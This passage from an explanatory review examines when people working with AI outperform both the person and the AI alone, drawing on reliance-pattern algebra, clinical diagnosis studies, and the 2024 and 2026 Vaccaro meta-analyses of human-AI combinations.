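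For measures where lower is better, such as error, the combination must score below both the human alone and the AI alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the standard definition treats synergy as a yes-or-no property. A lead of a tenth of a point therefore counts the same as a lead of ten points, so the scores are worth reporting along with the yes-or-no result.

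### Groups and individuals

Researchers usually compare averages, which can mislead in both directions. Suppose an AI system scores 70 alone. Without it, five people score 60 and five score 80, so the ten people also average 70. With the AI, the weaker five copy its answers and score 70, while the stronger five ignore it and still score 80. The average rises to 75, which is higher than the AI's score and the people's unaided average, but no one beat both their own unaided score and the AI's.

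Now suppose ten people each score 60 alone. With the same AI, three of them reach 80 and the other seven stay at 60. The average is 66, which is below the AI's 70, so the group shows no synergy. But three of its members beat their own score by 20 points and the AI's by 10.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, looked for such people in a classroom experiment. Sixty-nine participants played a game in which they ordered stock for three products without knowing future demand. In one version, they saw an order suggested by a standard inventory formula. In another, they saw the suggestion and reasoning of a language model that had considered the formula's output. Baek and colleagues treat the first version as the person working alone.

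Averaged over the three products, the combination scored 0.534 on a scale based on profit, about 10% more than the better baseline. For one product, a blazer, the average person working with the model scored 0.012 below the better of their own score and the model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% of people beat both scores on that product, with a 95% range of 12% to 58%.

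Nobody played the same product both alone and with the AI, so this estimate comes from comparing two groups. Suppose 70% of people would score 50 or less if they got the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 40% score 50 or less when they work with the AI. Even if all of that 40% came from the original 70%, the other 30% must have scored above 50 with the AI, so at least 30% of people beat both their own result and the AI's. Baek and colleagues repeat the calculation at every possible score and take the largest gap.

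They call the result conservative, but it is partly due to luck. The model's suggestions vary between runs, and the baseline is its average score over many runs, so someone who copied every suggestion would beat the baseline about half the time without adding anything. The share of people who improved on the model through their own judgement could therefore be lower than 30%.

### The ceiling

Imagine an adviser, or oracle, who always knows whether to follow the person or the AI. The combination would then be right whenever either of them was right:

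$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \text{share of cases on which both are wrong}.$$

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only five, so the ceiling is 20 right answers, compared with 12 for the AI and 10 for the person. Together they get 16 right, which is halfway from the AI's score to the ceiling.

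The combination in this example gets right three of the eight decisions that only the person had right and three of the five that both had wrong. It gets wrong two that the AI had right, for a net gain of four over the AI alone. Because a combination can correct decisions that both had wrong, the ceiling limits only combinations that choose between the two original answers. Hemmer and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. Comparing the doctor's reasons with the AI's might lead to the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour, which neither had proposed.

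If the AI is right on every case that the person gets right, the ceiling equals the AI's own score and no choice between their answers can produce synergy. But a high ceiling doesn't guarantee much useful knowledge. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins have a ceiling of 75%, because at least one coin is right three times out of four, but nobody could tell which coin to follow.

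Xu and colleagues also had difficulty recognising who was right. The model answered 68.9% of their mixed set of questions correctly, and people correctly answered another 8.9% of the set that the model got wrong, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78%. A system that passed questions to people when the model's confidence seemed low scored only 69.3%, partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

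### Eight reliance patterns

Researchers can see how a combination falls short of its ceiling by asking people to answer first, showing them the AI's answer, and then asking for a final decision. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in the knee MRI study and in a study where orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays.

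| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Campagner and colleagues' name | Spinal X-rays | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 4 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 9 | 238 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 38 | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 | 21 |
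| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 45 | 202 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 16 | 11 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 161 | 947 |
| | | | Total | 288 | 1,548 |

Some of the names are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, just means that the person accepted a good correction.

The totals are also larger than the description of the studies implies. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would make 84 decisions, not 288, and 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would make 1,440, not 1,548. The counts must include readings missing from the description. The counts illustrate the method well but are weaker evidence about these particular doctors and systems.

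### The condition for synergy

Campagner and colleagues derive the condition for synergy from these counts. Each count is written as $n$ with three digits, which stand for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, in that order. A 1 means right and a 0 means wrong. For example, $n_{101}$ is the number of times the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right.

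The combination is right in every pattern that ends in 1, and the AI is right in every pattern with 1 in the middle:

$$T = n_{001} + n_{011} + n_{101} + n_{111}, \qquad A = n_{010} + n_{011} + n_{110} + n_{111}.$$

Subtracting the second total from the first removes the patterns they share:

$$T - A = (n_{101} - n_{010}) - (n_{110} - n_{001}).$$

The person's own total, $H$, consists of the four patterns that begin with 1, and the same subtraction gives

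$$T - H = (n_{011} - n_{100}) - (n_{110} - n_{001}).$$

Synergy requires both differences to be positive, so

$$n_{101} - n_{010} > n_{110} - n_{001} \quad \text{and} \quad n_{011} - n_{100} > n_{110} - n_{001}.$$

The left side of the first condition is the number of times the person rightly overruled the AI minus the number of times they wrongly overruled it. The left side of the second is the number of times the AI corrected the person minus the number of times it misled them. Both conditions have the same right side, which covers cases where the person and the AI agreed on an answer but the final answer was different. It is the number of answers that changed from right to wrong minus the number that changed from wrong to right.

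If people never abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed, the right side is zero. Synergy then needs only $n_{101} > n_{010}$, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction, and $n_{011} > n_{100}$, which they call Algorithmic Correction. When the human and the AI disagree, the human must be right more often than wrong in the cases where the final answer matches the human's, and the AI must be right more often than wrong in the cases where it matches the AI's.

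| | Spinal X-rays | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Person rightly minus wrongly overruled the AI | 45 − 9 = 36 | 202 − 238 = −36 |
| AI corrected minus misled the person | 38 − 5 = 33 | 46 − 21 = 25 |
| Shared right answers abandoned minus shared wrong answers escaped | 16 − 10 = 6 | 11 − 1 = 10 |
| Combination minus AI | 36 − 6 = 30 | −36 − 10 = −46 |
| Combination minus person | 33 − 6 = 27 | 25 − 10 = 15 |

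On the X-rays, the orthopaedists and the AI together made 27 more correct decisions than the orthopaedists alone and 30 more than the AI alone. Accuracy was 79% for the orthopaedists, 78% for the AI and 88% for the two together. On the MRI scans, the radiologists and the AI together made 15 more correct decisions than the radiologists alone but 46 fewer than the AI alone.

The two studies had almost the same room for improvement, since the ceiling was about 95% in both. Doctors in both kept about nine in ten of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, but they differed in how often they accepted good corrections. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the orthopaedists ended up with the right answer 38 times out of 47, and the radiologists only 46 times out of 284. If the radiologists had accepted another 47 good corrections and changed nothing else, they would have beaten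 the AI.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the X-ray result to human and AI errors being largely unrelated. But the errors were nearly as unrelated on the MRI scans, where the doctor and the AI were both wrong on 5.4% of decisions, compared with the 4.7% we would expect from unrelated errors. Unrelated errors make synergy possible, but people still have to recognise which answer to trust.

The condition is exact because it is a rearrangement of the scores. Checking it requires the final answers, which already show whether the combination beat both parties, so it can't predict synergy. When synergy is absent, the condition shows which kind of mistake prevented it.

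It also shows that meeting a common standard called "appropriate reliance" may not be enough to outperform the AI working alone. People meet this standard if they accept good advice more often than they refuse it, and refuse bad advice more often than they accept it. Suppose the AI offers 100 good corrections and a person accepts 60. It also contradicts 40 of the person's right answers, and the person keeps 30. This meets the standard, but the person has rightly overruled the AI 30 times and wrongly overruled it 40 times, so the combination scores lower than the AI alone.

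Beating both the person and the AI requires information about the individual case, such as whether the scan is blurred or the patient is unusual. Someone who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 76% should follow the AI in every disagreement, and would then score exactly 80%, the same as the AI alone.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues apply the same analysis to seven clinical studies and find synergy in three. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how doctors responded when only the doctor or only the AI was right.

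| Study | AI system | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together | Good corrections accepted | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
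| Gastrointestinal bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |

All seven studies show augmentation. Three also show synergy, and these are the only three in which the doctors alone were better than the AI alone, so improving on the doctors also meant beating the AI. In the studies where the AI alone was better, doctors using it did not outperform it.

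Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so the combination loses the benefit of human judgement. The counts don't fit this explanation well, because doctors in the four studies without synergy overruled the AI too often, even though it was more accurate than they were. They kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but accepted only 16% to 41% of its good corrections.

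A stronger AI can also prevent synergy even if people respond to its advice in the same way. Suppose doctors keep 85% of their right answers when the AI is wrong and accept 40% of its good corrections. In 100 cases, only the doctor is right in ten and only the AI is right in another ten. The combination gains 4 cases from corrections and loses 1.5 to bad advice, so it beats both the doctor and the AI by 2.5. Now suppose a stronger AI replaces the first, so that only the doctor is right in five cases and only the AI is right in 20. The combination then beats the doctor by 7.25 cases, nearly triple the earlier augmentation, but there is no synergy because it falls 7.75 cases short of the AI alone.

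Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, including all four without synergy. Doctors accepted about four in five good corrections from the real systems, but no more than 41% from the simulated ones. The real systems may have shown doctors something they could check, or the tasks may have differed. Two real systems are too few to separate these explanations from the effect of the AI's strength.

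The size of the X-ray gain is also uncertain. If the 288 decisions were independent, the margin of error on the nine-point lead over the doctors would be about plus or minus six points. But the doctors saw only 12 images, so a few unusual ones could have strongly affected the result. The gain in the ulcerative colitis study is smaller, at 1.6 points, and more than half of it came from cases where the doctor and the AI had both been wrong and the final answer was right. Doctors might have made some of these corrections without an AI, just by looking at the case a second time.

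### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to differences in what the person and the AI know and in what they can do with the same information. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of the first difference in 1954. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction.

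Hemmer and colleagues tested this source by asking 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses. Everyone saw each house's location, size and number of rooms, the same information the AI model used. About half also saw a photograph. All participants made their own estimates, then saw the AI's and gave a final figure.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
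| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Together | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The combination's lead over the AI was about $3,000 without the photograph, which could easily be chance, and about $15,000 with it, which chance does not easily explain. The photograph let people contribute information the AI lacked, even though their own estimates were still much worse than the AI's. The developers could remove this advantage by giving the photograph to a model that can process images, so this kind of synergy may last only until the AI gets the same information.

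A second experiment tested the effect of differences in ability between people and AI. It asked 144 people to classify 15 distorted photographs, and each person worked with one of two AI models. Both models got four of the 15 images wrong (26.7%), but Hemmer and colleagues had trained one of them, the complementary model, to do well on images that people find difficult. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary model and 14.6% with the complementary model, so both combinations made fewer errors than people or the models alone.

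The complementary model raised the ceiling from about 80% to 98%, because it was rarely wrong on the same images as the people. People also achieved a larger share of the possible improvement than they had with the ordinary model, presumably because someone who clearly sees a dog can easily reject the label "airplane".

The improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that the two models had equal scores and made different mistakes. On the full set of test images, the complementary model was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. A developer who trains an AI to complement people may have to accept a system that is worse alone, which isn't worthwhile if people then ignore its advice.

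Baek and colleagues think people and AI can help each other even when their strengths are similar, because each can catch the other's mistakes as long as they don't always make the same ones. In their game, both used context to improve on the inventory formula. For example, both could detect that some orders had been lost and would never arrive. The language model sometimes missed this and followed the formula, which still counted the lost orders as stock on its way. People then ordered more than the model suggested.

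### Whether synergy is the right goal

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise four objections to using synergy as the gold standard for people working with AI. The first is that the concept lacks a theory. They find the account based on information and abilities too general, because it explains why a person and an AI might disagree but not how the two should settle it.

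They also object that researchers can establish synergy only once they know the right answers. A doctor looking at a scan today can't check whether the final diagnosis will be more accurate than both the doctor's initial diagnosis and the AI's. Past synergy also may not continue after a company updates its model or doctors change how they use it. But accuracy has the same limitations, and people still find past accuracy useful when deciding whom to trust.

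The third objection is that synergy is relative and concerns only accuracy. If a person and an AI are each right 50% of the time, a combination that is right 55% of the time shows synergy, but few patients would accept that accuracy in a diagnosis. An overall gain can also hide a loss for some groups. Suppose the combination gets five more cases right than the better party among 90 young patients, and two fewer among ten old ones. It shows synergy overall but makes care worse for the old patients.

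Finally, the definition ignores the size of the gain and what it costs. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

$$\text{net gain} = \Delta - \lambda c.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reduction in error compared with the better party alone, $c$ is the extra time or other resources that working together takes, and $\lambda$ is the smallest reduction in error an institution would accept per unit of $c$. Suppose working together prevents two errors in 1,000 cases but takes two extra minutes per case, or 2,000 minutes in total. An institution that requires one fewer error per 500 minutes would need four fewer errors, so its net gain is −2. For one that requires only one fewer error per 2,000 minutes, the net gain is +1.

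They illustrate the point with a forensic laboratory that compares recorded voices. Its examiner and its software are both reliable and usually agree, so combining them improves accuracy only slightly. Each additional check takes the examiner's time, has to withstand questioning in court, and delays other cases. The laboratory can reasonably decide not to pursue synergy.

Ferrario and colleagues still see a use for synergy. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person and an AI working together in a fixed way form such a process. The paper describes synergy as "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that a record of synergy is evidence that the process is reliable, but synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability.

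Synergy can't be necessary, because no combination can beat an AI that never makes mistakes, yet someone who simply follows that AI will always be right. Nor is synergy sufficient, they argue, because a human and an AI that both perform poorly can do slightly better together. They therefore also want tests under realistic conditions, proper training for users and monitoring after updates. They advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, because organisations might then pursue a small relative gain and neglect the other safeguards.

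This reply deals well with the perfect AI, but synergy may be the wrong measure for deciding whether to accept a team's answers. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a student, Jack, who checks an unreliable chatbot's mathematics and often catches its mistakes, while the chatbot sometimes catches his. They argue that Jack's record of synergy gives Lloyd, a classmate who wants to copy the homework, some reason to accept the answers. But Lloyd would learn more from how often the answers Jack and the chatbot produce together are right. If 95% are right, it hardly matters to him whether Jack alone would have managed 90% or 96%.

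Synergy is much better evidence about whether both parties are needed. Ferrario and colleagues also say that past synergy supports the claim that either party alone would have been less reliable. This matters to Jack, who has to decide whether checking the chatbot is worth his time, and to anyone else deciding how to divide the work.

Other researchers value joint performance for its effect on what companies build. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that tests of AI working alone implicitly reward systems that replace people. They fear that this will increase inequality and devalue human skills, and they want developers to measure teams of people and AI. They propose asking how much more effectively a person can achieve a goal with an AI. This measures augmentation, so a developer could score well with a system that would do better without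 its users. A test for synergy would fit their aim more closely, because a team can pass it only if the person contributes something.

### Choosing the baseline for a decision

The right baseline depends on the options available. If a doctor must make the final diagnosis, a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system should compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. In the MRI study, the scores to compare are 77% with the AI and 76% without it. The hospital can't use the AI alone, but the AI's own score of 80% is still useful because it shows that the doctors could gain more from the system than they do.

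The person-alone baseline should include whatever tools people already have, such as the online calculators in the retirement task. Baek and colleagues gave their "human alone" participants the inventory formula because businesses already use such formulas.

If the hospital could let the system decide alone, it also needs to compare 77% with 80%. The doctors' involvement lowers accuracy. The hospital might still keep them if the AI's mistakes are more dangerous, or if the doctors do other work that the test didn't measure. It should then count all the time the doctors spend on the scans as a cost, since the system alone would use none of it.

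Beating both the person and the AI matters most when an organisation can freely choose either one or the combination. It also matters when people are supposed to supervise an AI, because a supervisor who makes the AI's decisions worse offers little protection. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) treats synergy as a goal for this kind of oversight but warns that it is not the default. This is consistent with the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which the combination on average beat the person alone but not the better of the person and the AI.

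An organisation may be able to use different arrangements for different cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a method for comparing the decisions of people alone, people with AI and AI alone. It uses a study that randomly chooses whether to show the person the AI's recommendation in each case. The method can also identify when to show a recommendation and when the person should follow it. A hospital could then show doctors the AI's advice only for the kinds of scan where it helps.

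## What the pooled experiments show

By October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people did better with generative AI than alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.53 (95% range 0.45 to 0.61). On a test with a standard deviation of 12 points, that would be a gain of about six points.

Of the 451 experiments, 54 reported a score for the AI alone, giving 171 effect sizes. In those experiments, the person and AI together scored lower than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or about four points on the same test. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these experiments may differ systematically from the other 397, so the shortfall might not hold there.

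The combinations were compared only with whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. The paper's statement that combinations "underperformed either humans or AI working alone" sounds as if they did worse than both.

The choice of baseline probably makes the shortfall look slightly larger than it is. Researchers use the higher of the human and AI scores as the baseline, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Suppose people and an AI are equally good, and each average has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. The higher average will exceed the true value by about 0.11 standard deviations, so a combination exactly as good as either will seem to fall short by that much. This bias is smaller than 0.35 and almost disappears when one party is clearly better.

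### How AI agents ran the review

AI agents did most of the work that reviewers normally do by hand. Vaccaro and colleagues began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then looked for papers that cited the included studies or were cited by them, and by late October it had collected 15,495 records. Other agents read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. They then read the full texts, kept 420 and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The process repeats on a schedule, so the pooled averages will change as new papers appear.

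The agents accepted only peer-reviewed experiments in English that measured performance with and without generative AI. They rejected studies of simple prediction software, studies in which a person secretly played the AI, and studies that only asked people how they felt about the system. They also rejected preprints, so the review probably misses some of the newest models. Finally, they excluded papers if they couldn't find a readable copy.

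Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. The main agents used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 repeat the work on random samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the main agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The mismatches on full papers came from papers it couldn't open. This audit found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

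These checks are reassuring but small. Only about 16% of records passed the abstract stage, so two agents choosing at random at that rate would agree 74% of the time. Agreement of 90% therefore corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers.

Some errors would matter more than others. For example, an agent that mistook a standard error for a standard deviation in groups of 25 would make g five times too large, because a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people.

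### Variation, outliers and small studies

The results vary far more than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues report that 92.9% of the variation between effect sizes for augmentation, and 93.8% for synergy, does not come from sampling error (a measure called I²). A company choosing a tool for a particular task therefore can't expect to get the average result.

Eight of the 54 experiments in the synergy analysis were outliers, with results significantly different from what the others would predict. Removing them shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, which chance still doesn't easily explain. Removing 49 outliers from the augmentation analysis lowers the gain from 0.53 to 0.45. An unusual result isn't necessarily a mistake, so it isn't clear whether the outliers should be removed, but the existence of a shortfall is much more certain than its size.

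Augmentation also tended to be larger in smaller experiments. This can happen when researchers publish small studies that found a benefit and abandon those that didn't. Trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many results are missing from the published record, found none missing, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't rule out selective publication. Another possible explanation is that the large experiments mostly used crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, who are easy to recruit in large numbers and benefited less from AI than other participants.

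The same test showed no clear sign of this problem for synergy (p = 0.098), but 54 experiments may be too few to detect it.

### What goes with larger gains

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were (p = 0.007). This was mainly true of decision tasks, in which people choose between options or give a number. The AI had a larger lead over people on these tasks than on creation tasks, such as writing. Holzner and colleagues found that AI and people were about equally creative on average.

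Augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were larger when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Augmentation was also larger when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002).

Nobody randomly assigned these features across the papers, so they may not have caused the differences. For example, experiments in which the AI gives explanations might also use better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If 20 features made no difference, we would still expect about one to have a p-value below 0.05. The link between division of labor and synergy is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work will help, though it is a reason to run a controlled experiment.

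### The 2024 analysis of older systems

The same team had done a similar analysis by hand two years earlier. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. Each experiment had to test people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

In an earlier draft, the authors called any improvement over people alone "weak synergy". A referee objected, in comments included in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that Google and Photoshop also improve people's work and that synergy should benefit both parties. The authors then changed the term to "human augmentation" in response.

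| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451, of which 54 tested the AI alone |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 had an AI-alone score |
| Combination against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| The same comparisons without outliers | 0.60 and −0.25 | 0.45 and −0.20 |
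| Stronger AI | More augmentation, less synergy | More augmentation |
| Explanations | No clear difference | More augmentation |
| Division of labor | No clear difference | More augmentation and synergy |

The main pattern recurred in an almost entirely new set of studies. The differences between the two years' averages are small enough to be due to chance. In 2024, reported augmentation was again larger in small experiments.

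In the 2024 paper, the true synergy effects had a variance of about 1.19, or a standard deviation of 1.09, which is far larger than the average shortfall of 0.23. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of setups would show synergy despite the negative average. Similarly, in decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human-AI combination beat the better of the two alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%.

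Synergy depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people did three tasks using the same type of interface and an AI that was equally accurate on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%.

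In the pooled results too, the combination beat the better party by 0.39 in the 121 comparisons where people were stronger and fell short of it by 0.53 in the 249 where the AI was stronger. Weighting these two figures by the number of comparisons gives the overall result of −0.23. If the AI had been stronger in 90% of comparisons and nothing else had changed, the average would have been about −0.44, so a pooled synergy score can fall simply because AI has improved.

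Always using the AI alone would not clearly have worked better than combining it with people. Across all the experiments, the combinations scored 0.30 higher on average than the AI alone (−0.03 to 0.62), although that difference could be chance. They scored lower than the AI where it was stronger than people and 2.20 higher where it was weaker. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the paper, suggests that using either people alone or AI alone would have been more effective than the combinations. This is true only if someone had known which to choose for each task.

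The press release also emphasises creative work. Creation tasks had an average synergy of 0.19, against −0.27 for decision tasks, and chance does not easily explain the difference. But the range for creation tasks was −0.09 to 0.48, which includes zero, and it came from only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues do not repeat the finding in 2026.

Average synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which was described as a potential sign of progress. The 2026 average is well below the 2023 figure, although the newer experiments used different systems and tasks.

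In 2024, evidence about dividing the work was especially thin, with four effect sizes from three experiments. In one, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI system that then assessed patients. The combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted a person would have, and left the other images to a person. The combination scored 84%, compared with 67% for the person alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for people writing alone and 4.7 for the AI alone.

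### Trials with clinicians

Individual trials with clinicians fit the general pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors working on difficult kidney cases included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without help and 57.5% with suggestions from a language model. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%, so the doctors gained about half of what they would have gained by adopting its answers.

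The paper compares this result with two earlier trials. In one, access to a language model raised doctors' scores by only 2 percentage points (−4 to 8) over conventional resources, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. In the other, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%.

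The nephrology trial's control group had no other resources to consult, which may partly explain its larger gain.

### What the averages leave out

The pooled averages mix speed with accuracy and quality. Speed is a poor test of synergy because someone who waits for an AI's answer and then reads it can't finish before the AI does. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports that physicians took an average of 479 seconds per decision alone and 163 seconds with AI, while the AI alone took 86 seconds. The physicians saved about two thirds of their time, but the synergy effect is about −2.8, eight times the pooled shortfall. Such comparisons lower a pooled synergy score without showing that the collaboration went badly.

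Averages can also hide rare but serious errors. One of Nature Human Behaviour's referees argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch such errors, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, five of which cost $100,000 each and the rest $1,000 each. With a human supervisor there are 30 errors, but only one costs $100,000. The supervised AI is less accurate, but its errors cost $129,000 in total instead of $505,000. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending measures that weight errors by their cost.

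### Testing whether AI narrows the spread of scores

Hedges' g can't show whether AI brings people's scores closer together. But the agents have already extracted the standard deviations, so Vaccaro and colleagues could test this without new experiments.

Nakagawa, Poulin and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of variation*, set out a suitable measure for ecology, the log variability ratio, which some researchers call the log variance ratio. If $s_1$ and $n_1$ are the standard deviation and number of people with AI, and $s_0$ and $n_0$ are the same figures without it, then

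$$\ln VR = \ln\frac{s_1}{s_0} + \frac{1}{2(n_1-1)} - \frac{1}{2(n_0-1)},$$

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n_1-1)} + \frac{1}{2(n_0-1)}}.$$

A value of zero means the spread is the same with and without AI, and a negative value means it is narrower with AI. The last two terms of the first formula correct for small samples and cancel when the groups are the same size.

In the Chinese medicine study, the standard deviation of decision times fell from 169.5 seconds without AI to 35.2 seconds with it, based on 50 measurements. The log ratio is $\ln(35.2/169.5)$, or about −1.57, with a standard error of 0.14. This means the spread with AI was about 21% of the spread without it, with a 95% range of 16% to 28%.

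That calculation assumes two separate groups, but these measurements came in pairs. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (2025) covers the adjustment for paired scores. The study's own t-test implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the paired times, which narrows the range slightly, to 16–26%.

Shorter times usually vary less, so part of this change comes from the physicians working faster. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore also propose comparing coefficients of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. The coefficient falls from 0.35 to 0.22, so the physicians' times did become more alike, but the drop is 39% rather than the 79% found with the first ratio.

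The coefficient of variation works badly for test scores. Suppose people answer 20 equally difficult questions, and AI raises everyone's chance of a right answer from 50% to 95%. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points without AI and 5 points with it. The coefficient of variation falls by 77% if the researcher counts right answers, but more than quadruples if the researcher counts wrong ones. The log variability ratio is the same either way. It is still negative here because scores near 100% have little room to vary, so researchers should compare the result with the narrowing they would expect from luck alone.

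One experiment is rarely enough, because with 40 people in each group, even a 25% fall in spread could be due to chance. Pooling hundreds of experiments would give a much more precise average and might show whether the spread narrows more for some tasks than others.

The spread of scores can stay the same even when people benefit unequally. Suppose half of a group scores 40 without AI and 60 with it, while the other half scores 60 without AI and 40 with it. The average and the spread are unchanged, but everyone's score has moved by 20 points. Volkmann (2020) shows in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* that if the spread stays the same, the standard deviation of individual benefits can be anywhere from zero to twice the original standard deviation of scores, and in this example it is twice.

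The ratio also measures only part of consistency. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated the 2024 standard deviations from each person's average score, so a narrower spread would mean that people got more similar numbers of answers right. Two people who each get 12 out of 20 have the same score even if they got different questions right. To find out whether AI leads people to give the same answers and make the same mistakes, researchers need each person's answer to each question.

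## Why combinations fall short and what improves them

People can lose the benefit of an AI system's help by rejecting good advice (under-reliance) or accepting bad advice (over-reliance). Correcting one mistake can make the other worse, because someone who trusts the AI more will usually accept more of both its good and bad answers. People have to be able to tell good advice from bad to gain much from the AI's help.

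### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, or both. The AI system, CheXpert, is a 2019 image classifier that estimates the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The radiologists gave their own probabilities, which the researchers compared with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

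One measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, and a formula that combined the AI's judgments with the radiologists' scored 0.88. Most of the radiologists would therefore have done better by copying the AI. But access to its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

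The radiologists used the AI's predictions, which moved their own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. They worked with the odds that a condition is present:

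$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times \text{AI's evidence} + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI}).$$

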